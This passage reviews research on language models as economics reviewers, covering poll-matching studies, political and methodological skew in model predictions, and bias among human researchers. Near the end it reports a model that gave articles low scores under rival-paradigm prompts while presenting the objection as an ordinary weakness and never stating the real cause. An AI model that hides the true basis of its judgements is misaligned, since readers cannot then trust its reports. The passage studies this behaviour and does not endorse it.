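The Harvard study and those in economics, finance and medicine did not separate objections to method from other flaws or compare reviewers from rival schools. In King and Worthington's data, 114 of the 124 manuscripts had only one human review, so most papers had no second expert who could disagree. Experts in the field also chose the reviewers and may have tended to choose people who shared their view of method. The authors in Havranek and Irsova's experiment all write meta-analyses, so few of them can think the method worthless. Lu and colleagues' benchmark consists of decisions by three journals in one field.

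The makeup of the panel can decide the result. Suppose a model makes ten criticisms of the tariff study. Economists of both schools accept four of them, only those who build structural economic models accept another five, and nobody accepts the last. A referee from the school that compares regions also makes ten criticisms. Both schools accept four, only economists who compare regions accept another three, and nobody accepts the other three. The two reports are equally good on flaws that both schools recognise. But a panel of structural modellers would accept nine of the model's criticisms and four of the referee's, and would prefer the model's report. A panel from the other school would accept four of the model's and seven of the referee's, and would prefer the referee's report.

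A study could detect this by using manuscripts on a disputed subject, such as the effect of tariffs on employment, written by economists from both schools. Two referees from each school would review every manuscript, with pay and instructions like those at rapidPeer, and models would review the same files. The researchers would insert a coding error into some manuscripts and a reasoning gap into others, so that part of the test had known correct answers.

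They would then split all the reports into single criticisms and rewrite these in one plain style, which would remove most of the effects of length, polish and courtesy. Economists from both schools would read the manuscript and, without knowing who had made each criticism, judge whether it was right and whether it changed the paper's conclusion. As in the two-school test of ratings suggested earlier, criticisms that only one school accepted would count as objections to method, and those that both accepted would count as other flaws. Criticisms that neither school accepted would probably be false alarms. Experts miss things, so a few criticisms would end up in the wrong group, and the panel should discuss those on which members of the same school disagree.

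The researchers could then compare the models with the human referees on each group of criticisms. They could also check whether a model's method objections came mostly from one school and whether its reviews mentioned this. Such a study would be expensive, but part of it could start from existing material. King and Worthington's 134 human reviews already have AI counterparts, and a small panel from two schools could sort the criticisms in the reviews of economics papers.

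## What models say on questions that divide economists

An economist who reviews the steel tariff study already has a view of what tariffs usually do. A model told to review it as an expert economist was trained on the writing of many economists who disagree with each other. Its critique might reflect the most common view, the view that best fits the evidence in its training text, or a compromise that no economist holds, and a reader usually can't tell which. Polls of economists help because researchers can put the same questions to a model and compare its answers with the experts' votes.

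### The Clark Center's panels

Researchers most often use polls from the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The center, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), has polled US economists since 2011 and now also runs European and finance panels. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes the members as senior faculty at the most elite research universities.

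Panelists read a short statement about policy and choose "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree" or "strongly disagree". They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. In the panel's launch text, as quoted by the website Adam Smith, Esq., "uncertain" means a panelist knows the subject and finds the evidence ambiguous. A panelist who doesn't feel qualified to judge can choose "no opinion". Since September 2022, the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* has used only two words for the size of an effect, to reduce arguments over wording. "Substantial" means large enough to matter for the behaviour involved, and "measurable" means only that the direction is clear.

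Some votes are close to unanimous. In 2018, the panel considered whether global supply chains had made import tariffs substantially more costly than they would have been 25 years earlier. Weighted by confidence, 33 percent strongly agreed, 61 percent agreed, and the rest were uncertain, according to the Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy*. The Clark Center has also polled economists about method, including whether researchers who want credible research designs often seek "good answers instead of good questions".

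Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the first 80 questions and found far more agreement than the profession's reputation suggests. Only 6 percent of answers opposed the consensus, and 32 questions had no opposing answers. But this definition of consensus is generous, because it does not count "uncertain" as opposition. On one question about the Federal Reserve, 41 percent were uncertain and 54 percent disagreed to some degree, which counted as consensus because nobody agreed with the statement. When Gordon and Dahl treated "uncertain" as a separate answer, 30 percent of responses differed from the most common one.

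Economists agreed most on questions with a large academic literature. Those questions had 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers than questions with no literature, and 8 points fewer answers that opposed the consensus. Gordon and Dahl also looked for rival camps, using questions where one answer fitted the free-market approach associated with Chicago and the other reflected concern about inequality or market failure. They found no sign that the same economists consistently chose the same side. Members of the same department were no more likely to agree with one another than with anyone else.

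The panel doesn't represent all economists, however. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* answers Gordon and Dahl with a survey of economics professors in which Democrats and Republicans often gave quite different answers. In that survey, 49.3 percent opposed raising the minimum wage. Economists who agree about policy can also disagree about method. Two economists may both think that tariffs are costly while one of them considers regional comparisons worthless as evidence.

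### How often models gave the most common answer

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, gave 15 models 885 statements that the three panels had considered between 2011 and January 2026. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it for one of the five answers, a one- or two-sentence reason, and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. They compared the replies with 45,983 responses from 179 economists, and counted a model as accurate if it chose the experts' most common answer.

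| | Exact match | Within one step on the scale | Mean confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% | 7.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 8.4 |
| Individual experts | 52.4% | not reported | 5.8 |

The other ten models scored between 54 and 62 percent. Individual economists gave the panel's most common answer 52.4 percent of the time, so 13 of the 15 models gave that answer more often than the panel's members did. Those 13 models are good predictors of the panel's vote, but they are not necessarily better economists than its members.

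The scores would be easier to interpret next to those of a program that always answered "agree". That answer accounts for 41 percent of the answers from experts who expressed a view, and it is probably the most common answer on an even larger share of statements, so the program might score nearly as well as some of these models. Gürdal and Torul don't report this comparison, but they do report correlations of 0.51 to 0.78 between the models' answers and the experts' average answers. A program that always gave the same answer would show no such correlation, so the models clearly distinguish between statements.

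The figures for answers within one step favour cautious models, because "uncertain" is one step from both "agree" and "disagree". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on this measure and also chose "uncertain" most often, on about a third of the statements.

### Mild answers and high confidence

The models almost never chose "strongly agree", which Gürdal and Torul attribute to training that rewards neutral-sounding replies. The models could not abstain, so the fairest comparison leaves out the 17.9 percent of expert responses that gave no opinion.

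| Answer | Experts, all responses | Experts who gave a view | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The models avoided strong agreement, but on average they took a side on 87 percent of statements, compared with 74 percent for the economists. The models differed widely, and Grok 4.1 chose "uncertain" less than 1 percent of the time. The models were also more confident, averaging 7.5 out of 10 compared with the economists' 5.8.

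Gürdal and Torul describe several models as severely overconfident, especially Grok 4.1, whose confidence averaged 8.4 although it matched the panel only 45 percent of the time. But 13 of the 15 models did better than the human experts on a standard measure of the gap between stated confidence and match rate. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to the many settled questions, on which the models' confidence was appropriate.

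Both comparisons have a more basic problem. An economist who is 9 out of 10 sure that a tariff will cost jobs isn't predicting that most colleagues will agree. The most confident panelists matched the majority less often than moderately confident ones, probably because people who knowingly hold a minority view tend to be sure of it. The prompt didn't ask the models to predict the panel's vote either, so a model that confidently disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily overconfident.

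A more useful test is whether a model becomes less confident on questions where qualified experts disagree. When the standard deviation of the expert votes rose by one point on the five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 2.5 points out of 10, but Grok 4.1's fell by only 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also chose "uncertain" more often as the experts' disagreement grew. A reader could therefore learn something about expert disagreement from its caution, but hardly anything from Grok 4.1's. Even so, none of the five answers means "economists are split on this", so a model could mention a split only in its one or two sentences of reasons.

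### Turning written reasons into a vote

Gürdal and Torul suspected that the models' written reasons contained stronger opinions than the answers they chose. To measure this, they scored each reason on the scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

They first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications for each statement, one for each possible answer. An OpenAI program then turned every justification and every model's reasons into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the texts are, and a value closer to 1 means greater similarity. If $e_m$ is the embedding of model $m$'s reasons and $r_k$ is the embedding of the sample justification for answer $k$, the weight on that answer is

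$$\pi_{m,k} = \frac{\exp(\cos(e_m, r_k)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} \exp(\cos(e_m, r_j)/T)}, \qquad T = 0.01$$

The five weights add up to 1, and the expected vote is their weighted average:

$$\hat{v}_m = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \cdot \pi_{m,k}$$

Suppose a model's reasons have similarities of 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.69 to the five justifications, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The formula gives a weight of 0.72 to "agree", 0.27 to "strongly agree", 0.01 to "uncertain" and almost nothing to the other two. The expected vote is about 4.25.

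By this measure, "strongly agree" has an average weight of 22.3 percent in the models' reasons, although the models chose that answer 0.1 percent of the time. "Strongly disagree" has an average weight of 13.9 percent, and the experts chose it in 3.1 percent of responses. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the reasons express much stronger convictions than the votes.

The method may exaggerate this. Because *T* is small, a difference of 0.01 in similarity gives one answer 2.7 times the weight of another. If the last similarity in the example were 0.71 instead of 0.69, the expected vote would rise from 4.25 to 4.72, which rounds to "strongly agree". Gürdal and Torul report that moderate changes in *T* don't affect their main findings, but that doesn't show that the similarities measure strength of opinion. A reason of one or two sentences also has little room for qualifications, so it may resemble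 a strong justification simply because it is short.

The expected votes matched the experts' most common answer only 29 to 38 percent of the time, much less often than the models' chosen answers did. Gürdal and Torul infer that the models often reach the expected answer by different reasoning from the experts', but the gap could equally mean that the conversion is noisy. They could test this by applying the conversion to the panelists' own published comments and seeing whether it recovers the panelists' votes. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have an advantage, because it wrote the justifications and was one of the models tested.

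### Is the match an illusion?

Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' apparent expertise is "often an illusion sustained by training-data density", meaning that the models do well because their training text contains many statements of the consensus rather than because they can reason about economics. Their evidence comes from changes in accuracy over time and from statements published after a model's training data ended.

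The models matched the panel slightly less well on more recent statements. The models' average distance from the most common answer grew by 0.007 of a step per year, or about a tenth of a step over the whole period. Controlling for how much the experts disagreed removed about 74 percent of this trend, and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The link between accuracy and disagreement among economists is much clearer, though partly because Gürdal and Torul count the economists' most common answer as correct. If 14 economists agree with a statement, 13 are uncertain and 13 disagree, the correct answer is "agree", but it would be "disagree" if one economist switched sides. It is hard to fault a model for giving a different answer when 26 of the 40 economists did too. Gürdal and Torul warn that the most common answer may not be the right one.

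The second test compared errors on statements from just before and just after the end of a model's training data. A model that relied on memorised answers should suddenly get worse after that point. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.21 of a step, which was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's fell by 0.05, which was not (*p* = 0.664). Only these two models, both old, had enough later statements for the test. A rough calculation from the two *p*-values suggests that the difference between the models is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.09), so the test provides only weak evidence that one memorised more than the other.

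Gemini's error may also have jumped because the model lacked facts, rather than because it had memorised earlier votes. Statements published after its training data ended often concern new policies and events, and an economist who had missed a year of news would do worse on them too.

Gürdal and Torul used expert agreement to infer how much text about each statement the training data contained, without measuring it directly. But Gordon and Dahl found that economists agree most on subjects with a large literature, which are also the subjects with the most evidence. A model that reasoned well from evidence would do best on the same statements as a model that merely repeated the consensus. The results can't distinguish the two, so "illusion" is too strong a word for their findings.

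New polls could test whether models match economists' views because they memorised the votes. In autumn 2026, the Clark Center asked its US panel about a proposal to make universities pay $70,000 per student before first recommending international students for temporary work in the United States. A researcher could give models the proposal and the relevant background, but not the votes. If the models matched the panel as well as they do on older statements that divided economists just as much, memorised votes could not be the explanation.

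Such a test should also vary the prompt, because Gürdal and Torul used only one. It should let models reason at length, which only two of the DeepSeek models did in the original study. Neither did especially well, but leading models have changed a great deal since then.

### Whose votes the models matched

Models that follow the written record may agree more with its most prominent contributors. Gürdal and Torul tested this by comparing economists who had responded to the same statement. For 13 of the 15 models, the answer was significantly more likely to match a Nobel laureate's than an ordinary panelist's, by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

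They made a similar comparison between two groups of universities. Economists call the market-oriented tradition associated with Chicago "freshwater", after the Great Lakes, and the more interventionist tradition of coastal universities "saltwater". Gürdal and Torul counted panelists at Chicago and Stanford's Hoover Institution as freshwater, and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 points more likely to match a freshwater economist than one from neither group, and 1.9 points more likely to match a saltwater economist. For GPT-5.2, the two figures were nearly equal.

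Gürdal and Torul report a significant freshwater bias in 13 of 15 models, but that result comes from comparing freshwater economists with panelists who were neither freshwater nor saltwater. When they compared freshwater with saltwater economists directly, 10 of the 15 models were closer to the freshwater side. A fair coin tossed 15 times would land heads at least 10 times about 15 percent of the time. An economist's university is also a crude sign of their school of thought, since Gordon and Dahl found no tendency for colleagues to vote alike.

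Neither result shows that the models give extra weight to what these economists wrote. Models usually choose common answers, so they will agree more with any group that votes with the majority more often than others do. The comparison also counts abstentions among its 45,983 responses, and a model could never match those. If laureates or Chicago economists abstained less than their colleagues, the models would seem to favour them. In their written reasons, the models leaned the other way, towards simulated versions of two more interventionist economists.

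The models agreed with one another much more often than the economists did. Pairs of models gave the same answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for pairs of economists. On the third of statements that most divided the economists, the figures were 61 and 31 percent. This is partly because the models avoided "strongly agree", which left them fewer answers to differ over, but their votes also correlated more closely. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same one. The same answer from five models about a disputed tariff is therefore not equivalent to agreement among five independent experts.

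### Can a model speak for one school?

A user could try to avoid a blended answer by asking for each school's view separately. For a critique, the user would request the objections of an economist who builds structural models and, separately, those of one who compares regions. Language models readily produce both, but members of each school might not recognise the views as their own.

The closest test comes from philosophy, another field with lasting disagreements. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialties and where they had studied, and asked the models to answer a survey as each person would. The real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers.

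The models also exaggerated how strongly philosophers' specialisms predict their views. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points. In four models' answers, specialists in the philosophy of biology were also much more likely than others to hold a biological view of personal identity, although the survey found no significant difference. But GPT-5.1 correctly linked specialising in the philosophy of religion with belief in God, which 78 percent of those specialists hold.

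Some of this exaggeration comes from asking for a single best guess. Suppose 60 percent of structural modellers and 40 percent of economists who compare regions think a tariff raised employment. If a model gives the most likely answer for each economist, it will answer yes for every structural modeller and no for everyone else. The gap between the schools grows from 20 points to 100, and all disagreement within each school disappears. Shi and Haupt used a setting that makes models give their most likely answer, so their results don't prove that the models hadn't learned the real spread of views. But a user who asks what a Chicago economist would say also gets a best guess, which may be a caricature for the same reason.

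Models reproduce averages more easily. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), simulated physicists and philosophers of science rated 30 statements, and their mean ratings were, on average, within 8 or 9 percentage points of the real groups', though again with a smaller spread. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which models described the distribution of a group's answers better than they simulated it. It is therefore probably better to ask a model what share of trade economists would accept an objection, and why the rest would reject it, than to ask it to play a trade economist.

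Giving a model an expert's job description seems to add little. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o imitate a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters, using 2,368 descriptions of people with economic expertise. The descriptions did not improve the forecasts, which were about as accurate as the human panel's but varied much less. A person's past survey answers help more. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that a model imitated company finance chiefs best when it had these answers, and predicted first-time respondents poorly.

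Models are better at mentioning several sides than these imitations might suggest. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models explaining their choices in difficult medical cases usually discussed values that favoured each option before settling on one, and their average score for this coverage was 0.86 out of 1. But the score only measures whether a value comes up, and a model can mention a position while stating it badly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a test of coverage must also check whether people hold the views or find them defensible, and must not count paraphrases of one view as several.

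The Clark Center's records would allow such a test in economics. They include each panelist's votes and written comments, so a researcher could give a model one economist's record up to a certain date and ask it to argue that economist's position on later statements. The economist could then judge whether they would endorse the argument.

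## Political and methodological leanings

A model is skewed if its errors or judgements fall more often on one political or methodological side than on the other. Its opinions on policy statements are a poor guide to how fairly it would check a study. Suppose twenty tariff studies each contain one coding error, which exaggerates job losses in ten of the studies and understates them in the other ten. A model that catches eight of the exaggerations and five of the understatements is skewed, even if it declines to say what it thinks of tariffs. If a model openly favours free trade but catches seven of each, it is not skewed.

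Skew in a critic also makes its findings harder to interpret. A critic that looks harder for errors on one side will report one-sided errors even in balanced research, so the one-sided error count in the 2026 AI audit of Saez and Zucman could reflect skew in the critic.

Most research on political bias in models has measured opinions. It generally finds that models lean left on questionnaires, although small differences in question format can change the result a lot. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measured errors instead.

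### Predicting what studies found

One study builds on EconCausal, a collection of 10,490 findings about cause and effect from leading economics and finance journals. Each entry describes a setting, a cause and an outcome, and records whether the reported effect was positive, negative, mixed or not significant. A model reads everything except the reported effect and has to predict it.

To find the politically contested entries, Lee and colleagues asked four models what effect someone who favours active government would expect in each case, and what effect someone who favours free markets would expect. They gave the models the paper's title and the setting but not the result. If at least three models gave usable answers, the researchers took a majority vote for each side and called the entry contested if the two majorities differed. The effect of a minimum wage on employment is a typical contested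 case, while both sides expect an oil price shock to raise inflation. This left 1,056 contested cases, about a tenth of the collection. The published result matched the pro-intervention expectation in 507 of them, the pro-market expectation in 371, and neither in the other 178.

Lee and colleagues then tested 20 models and calculated two measures from the 878 cases that matched one side:

$$\text{accuracy gap} = \text{accuracy on pro-intervention results} - \text{accuracy on pro-market results}$$

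$$\text{directional bias} = 100 \times \frac{E_{\text{intervention}} - E_{\text{market}}}{E_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{intervention}}$ is the number of wrong answers that match the pro-intervention expectation, $E_{\text{market}}$ is the number that match the pro-market one, and $E_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of wrong answers. If a study found that a minimum wage reduced employment and the model predicts that it did not, the model has made a pro-intervention error.

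Suppose a model gets 375 of the 507 pro-intervention results right (74 percent) and 241 of the 371 pro-market results (65 percent). Its accuracy gap is 9 points, and it makes 132 errors on the first group and 130 on the second, or 262 in total. Suppose also that it gave the pro-market answer in 100 of the 132 errors and the pro-intervention answer in 110 of the 130, and answered "no effect" or "mixed" in the rest. Its directional bias is then 100 × (110 − 100)/262, or about +3.8.

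| | Accuracy on pro-intervention results | Accuracy on pro-market results | Accuracy gap (points) | Directional bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
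| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the published result was pro-intervention. The gap was larger for open models, which anyone can download, than for closed ones. The gap reversed slightly for Gemini 3 Flash and the two larger Claude models. But with this many cases, chance alone could easily move one model's gap by about 6 points in either direction, so the gaps for these three models and Grok 4.1 Fast can't be distinguished from zero. The most recent models in the study tended to have the smallest gaps, and developers have released newer ones since.

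The gap also varied by field, averaging 20.2 points in health care, 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, and 1.0 in trade. At most 38 of the contested cases concerned trade, far too few to tell a gap of 1 point from one of 10, so the small gap there doesn't show that models critique tariff studies more reliably.

The models show a larger weakness in the 178 cases where the published result matched neither side's expectation, presumably mostly because the study found no effect or a mixed one. The reported averages imply that closed models got only about a fifth of these right. Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly half right, and GPT-4o-mini about one in twenty. Most of the models seem to predict by default that a policy will have an effect, which could make them too critical of a study that finds none.

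### What a guesser with no politics would score

Of the 878 results in the answer key, 57.7 percent were pro-intervention. Among the models' predictions that matched either side's expectation, nearly the same share, 59.5 percent, were pro-intervention.

A model with no political preference could still be more accurate on pro-intervention results than on pro-market ones. Suppose that a model recalled the published result in 40 percent of cases and guessed in the rest. If it had learned how often results of this kind come out each way, it would guess the pro-intervention answer 57.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy would then be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.577, or 74.6 percent, on pro-intervention results and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.423, or 65.4 percent, on pro-market results. The gap of about 9 points is roughly what the closed models averaged.

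This guesser would have no directional bias, since it would make about 129 errors in each direction. The closed models' average bias of +2.3 is close to zero. The open models' average of +7.3 is harder to explain as guessing in proportion to the published record, so the case that they really lean is stronger.

If a model got 30 percent of each kind of result wrong, always by choosing the other side's answer, it would be equally accurate on both but would make 152 pro-market errors and 111 pro-intervention ones, for a directional bias of about −15. Because the groups differ in size, a model that makes errors like these can't score zero on both measures. Much of Claude Opus 4.6's −10.2 probably comes from the difference in group size and not from a preference for markets. When Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of cases from each side, the number of models with a positive directional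 bias rose from 15 to 18.

The accuracy gap is still harmful, whatever its cause, because users who ask a model what a policy did will get a wrong answer more often when the research supports the pro-market view. But the gap isn't good evidence that the closed models prefer government intervention.

### Labels, difficulty and wording

Models assigned the political labels, so their assumptions about what each side believes could have shaped the results. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications; one accepted 93.6 percent and the other 98.4 percent. This is only partly reassuring, because the professors only judged whether each label was valid, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at the same one independently. The labelling models were also given the papers' titles, which sometimes reveal the finding, and they may have memorized well-known papers.

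To test whether pro-market results are simply harder to predict, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each case for difficulty, then paired cases of the same difficulty and field. The average gap over all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. In a regression that also controlled for the sign of the published effect, the odds of a correct prediction were still about 50 percent higher for pro-intervention results. However, neither check rules out the proportional guesser, who would guess the same way regardless of difficulty.

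The wording of the prompt made little difference. Across five alternative prompts, the average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones. Showing a model one solved example in which the pro-market expectation had turned out to be right did not reliably help either.

Some of the asymmetry seems to come from the text models learn from. Two Qwen models already had gaps of 10 to 12 points before their developers trained them to follow instructions. This training made both more accurate overall but widened the gaps to 16 and 20 points.

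The hardest objection to answer is that each "correct" answer is the estimate from one paper about one setting. Economists have published studies in which minimum wages cost jobs and studies in which they didn't, so a model that can accurately describe the whole literature can still be wrong about any one study. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that publication may also be selective, since some questions and results are more likely to reach a leading journal.

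Their test also has models make predictions rather than critique papers. A model that predicts a tariff will cost jobs may look harder for flaws in a paper that finds the tariff created jobs, or it may examine papers with either finding in the same way. The predictions alone can't show which it would do.

### Why another study finds the opposite lean

Gürdal and Torul concluded that most models lean towards market-oriented economists, because the models' votes on policy statements matched those economists' votes slightly more often. Lee and colleagues instead tested whether a model's errors about published findings favour one side, which may be why the two studies seem to contradict each other.

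The same model can look pro-market in its votes and pro-intervention in its prediction errors. If it usually gives the majority answer, its votes will look pro-market whenever market-oriented economists side with the majority more often than others do. Its training data may also include many studies in which regulation worked well, leading it to predict too often that the next study will find the same.

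The tasks differ as well. A vote on whether a policy is a good idea involves values, such as how much inequality matters, while the sign of an effect doesn't depend on them. Not all of Gürdal and Torul's results suggest a pro-market lean, either. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate John Cochrane, a market-oriented economist, and Daron Acemoglu, a more interventionist one. On the 346 statements where the two imitations clearly disagreed, 14 of the 15 models gave written reasons closer to those of the Acemoglu imitation. In health, education and welfare, the models chose "agree" 72 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the experts. Lee and colleagues also found their largest gaps in those areas, although agreeing with a statement is pro-intervention only if the statement itself favours intervention.

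The studies are easier to reconcile for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest tilt towards market-oriented economists among the five leading models that Gürdal and Torul examined most closely, and it was one of the few models without a pro-intervention gap in Lee and colleagues' test. GPT-5.2 had no tilt in the votes and a 10-point pro-intervention gap in the predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was therefore more pro-market than GPT-5.2 in both studies. Two models are little evidence, but the studies may differ less in how they rank models than in where they place neutral.

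### Does the literature lean?

If researchers' politics influence their findings, published results are not a neutral baseline. A model that learned the literature perfectly would show no skew on Lee and colleagues' measures but would still reproduce any political lean in it.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for such an influence in the experiment described earlier, in which 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Before the analysis began, the teams' members had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration, and the rest as moderate.

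The three groups' average estimates were close together. But after Borjas and Breznau controlled for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, the pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher than the anti-immigration teams', the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. Five research design decisions explained about two thirds of the difference. They included whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, and whether to combine questions about different social programmes into one outcome. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of these decisions that produced the most negative estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that produced the most positive ones.

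Other participants had reviewed the designs without seeing the results or knowing whose they were. They gave the moderate teams the highest scores and the pro-immigration teams the lowest. This might mean that strong views lead to worse research, but Borjas and Breznau point out that the reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, and that an unconventional design can be closer to the truth.

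The finding is now in dispute. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the published numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error, which effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that teams can be effectively excluded because the analysis compares teams with the same mix of disciplines, so a team alone in its category can't affect the estimate. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the coding, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false and stand by their conclusions.

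Part of this dispute can be checked, since anyone with the code can see whether the four teams influenced the result. But whether their absence is an error depends on how to classify teams from several disciplines, and on whether to control for discipline at all. Borjas and Breznau say researchers must control for it, because training may affect both a researcher's politics and choice of methods. Auspurg and Brüderl reply that an effect that appears only after adding a control often indicates a badly specified analysis, unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it.

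Each side also reran the analysis in many ways and got the result it had argued for. Borjas and Breznau found an effect of ideology in 88 percent of 883 versions, using a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Auspurg and Brüderl found no effect in 81 of 84. Each side chose which versions counted as reasonable, so the totals do little to resolve the disagreement.

Even if the original estimates are right, they are weak evidence of which way a literature leans. The 31 pro-immigration teams would have pulled the average estimate up a little, and the 9 anti-immigration teams would have pulled it down by more per team. These effects nearly cancel, leaving a net shift of about 0.005. A literature's lean depends on how many researchers hold each view and how far each group's estimates are from those of the moderates. Nine teams are too few to estimate that distance well, and the researchers'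 politics were not randomly assigned.

A commenter on the blog post questioned whether "immigration increases support for the welfare state" is the pro-immigration answer, since some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce that support. The same problem affects Lee and colleagues' labels whenever people on one political side disagree about what they want a study to find.

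### Reversing the result

A researcher can test for political bias by changing only a study's conclusion. Borjas and Breznau describe two such experiments on human reviewers. In the first, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about the well-being of student activists who had occupied a campus building. Half read that the activists were better off than other students, and half read that they were worse off. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists were better off. In the second, Norwegian researchers rated the same research design more highly when its conclusion supported left-liberal views.

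The method suits language models well because a model can review each version with no memory of the other. A researcher could give it the steel tariff study as written, then a version in which employment in the exposed regions rises by 1.2 percent and the authors claim that the country gained 120,000 jobs. Both versions have the same reasoning gap, because they infer a national total from regional results. If the model reports the gap in one version but misses it in the other across many such pairs, it is skewed. Researchers can detect this without knowing the true effects of tariffs.

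The comparison should focus on flaws in the study. A model may reasonably rate one result as more surprising than the other and request stronger evidence for it, but its judgment of whether the control group is adequate should be the same in both versions.

AI developers use a similar idea to test how models handle political conversation. In 2025, Anthropic published a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests to argue for and against the same policy. An AI judge then checks whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses either request. OpenAI's test from the same year uses questions on political topics, worded with different slants, and checks replies for faults such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. These tests can detect a model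 that writes a full essay for one party and three sentences for the other. They don't compare the replies with evidence, so two replies could be rated equally helpful even if one contained five false claims and the other none. They also don't test whether a model checks studies with opposite conclusions equally carefully for mistakes.

### Leanings about method

A model could treat left and right alike and still favour one school's methods. The clearest evidence of this comes from sociology. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score journal articles from rival paradigms, roughly what this discussion has called schools. The model read each title and abstract and gave a score from 1 to 4, using the guidelines for assessors in the UK's national research assessment. In some prompts, the researchers asked only for a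 score. In others, they first told the model that it believed in the article's paradigm or in the rival one, and sometimes added that it opposed the other side.

In the first experiment, with 1,490 articles, scores were highest when the model followed the article's own paradigm and lowest when it followed the rival paradigm and opposed the article's. Prompts opposing the article's paradigm lowered scores more than prompts supporting it raised them. But ChatGPT chose the pairs of paradigms and wrote the database searches used to find the articles, and a check found that only 66 percent of the articles belonged to the intended paradigm.

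Thelwall and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 3,940 articles and better searches, which raised that share to 87 percent. The prompts now only described a belief, without naming a paradigm, and the strongest ones said that the model attached "less value" to the rival belief. In seven of the ten paradigms, articles still got their lowest average score with these strongest prompts. Interpretivist research, which studies how people make sense of their everyday lives, had the largest drop in scores. It scored much lower when the prompt said that science can objectively measure social facts.

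The model did not disclose the cause in its written reports. Thelwall and colleagues found none in which it justified a low score by saying that the article belonged to the wrong paradigm. In one report, it criticised a lack of "comprehensive empirical analysis", which may have been an objection from the rival paradigm, but a reader would take it for an ordinary weakness. In economics, a user might tell a model that it is an expert in structural economic models and then ask it to review a regional comparison. If the model behaved in the same way, it would present an objection to the method as a general lack of rigour.

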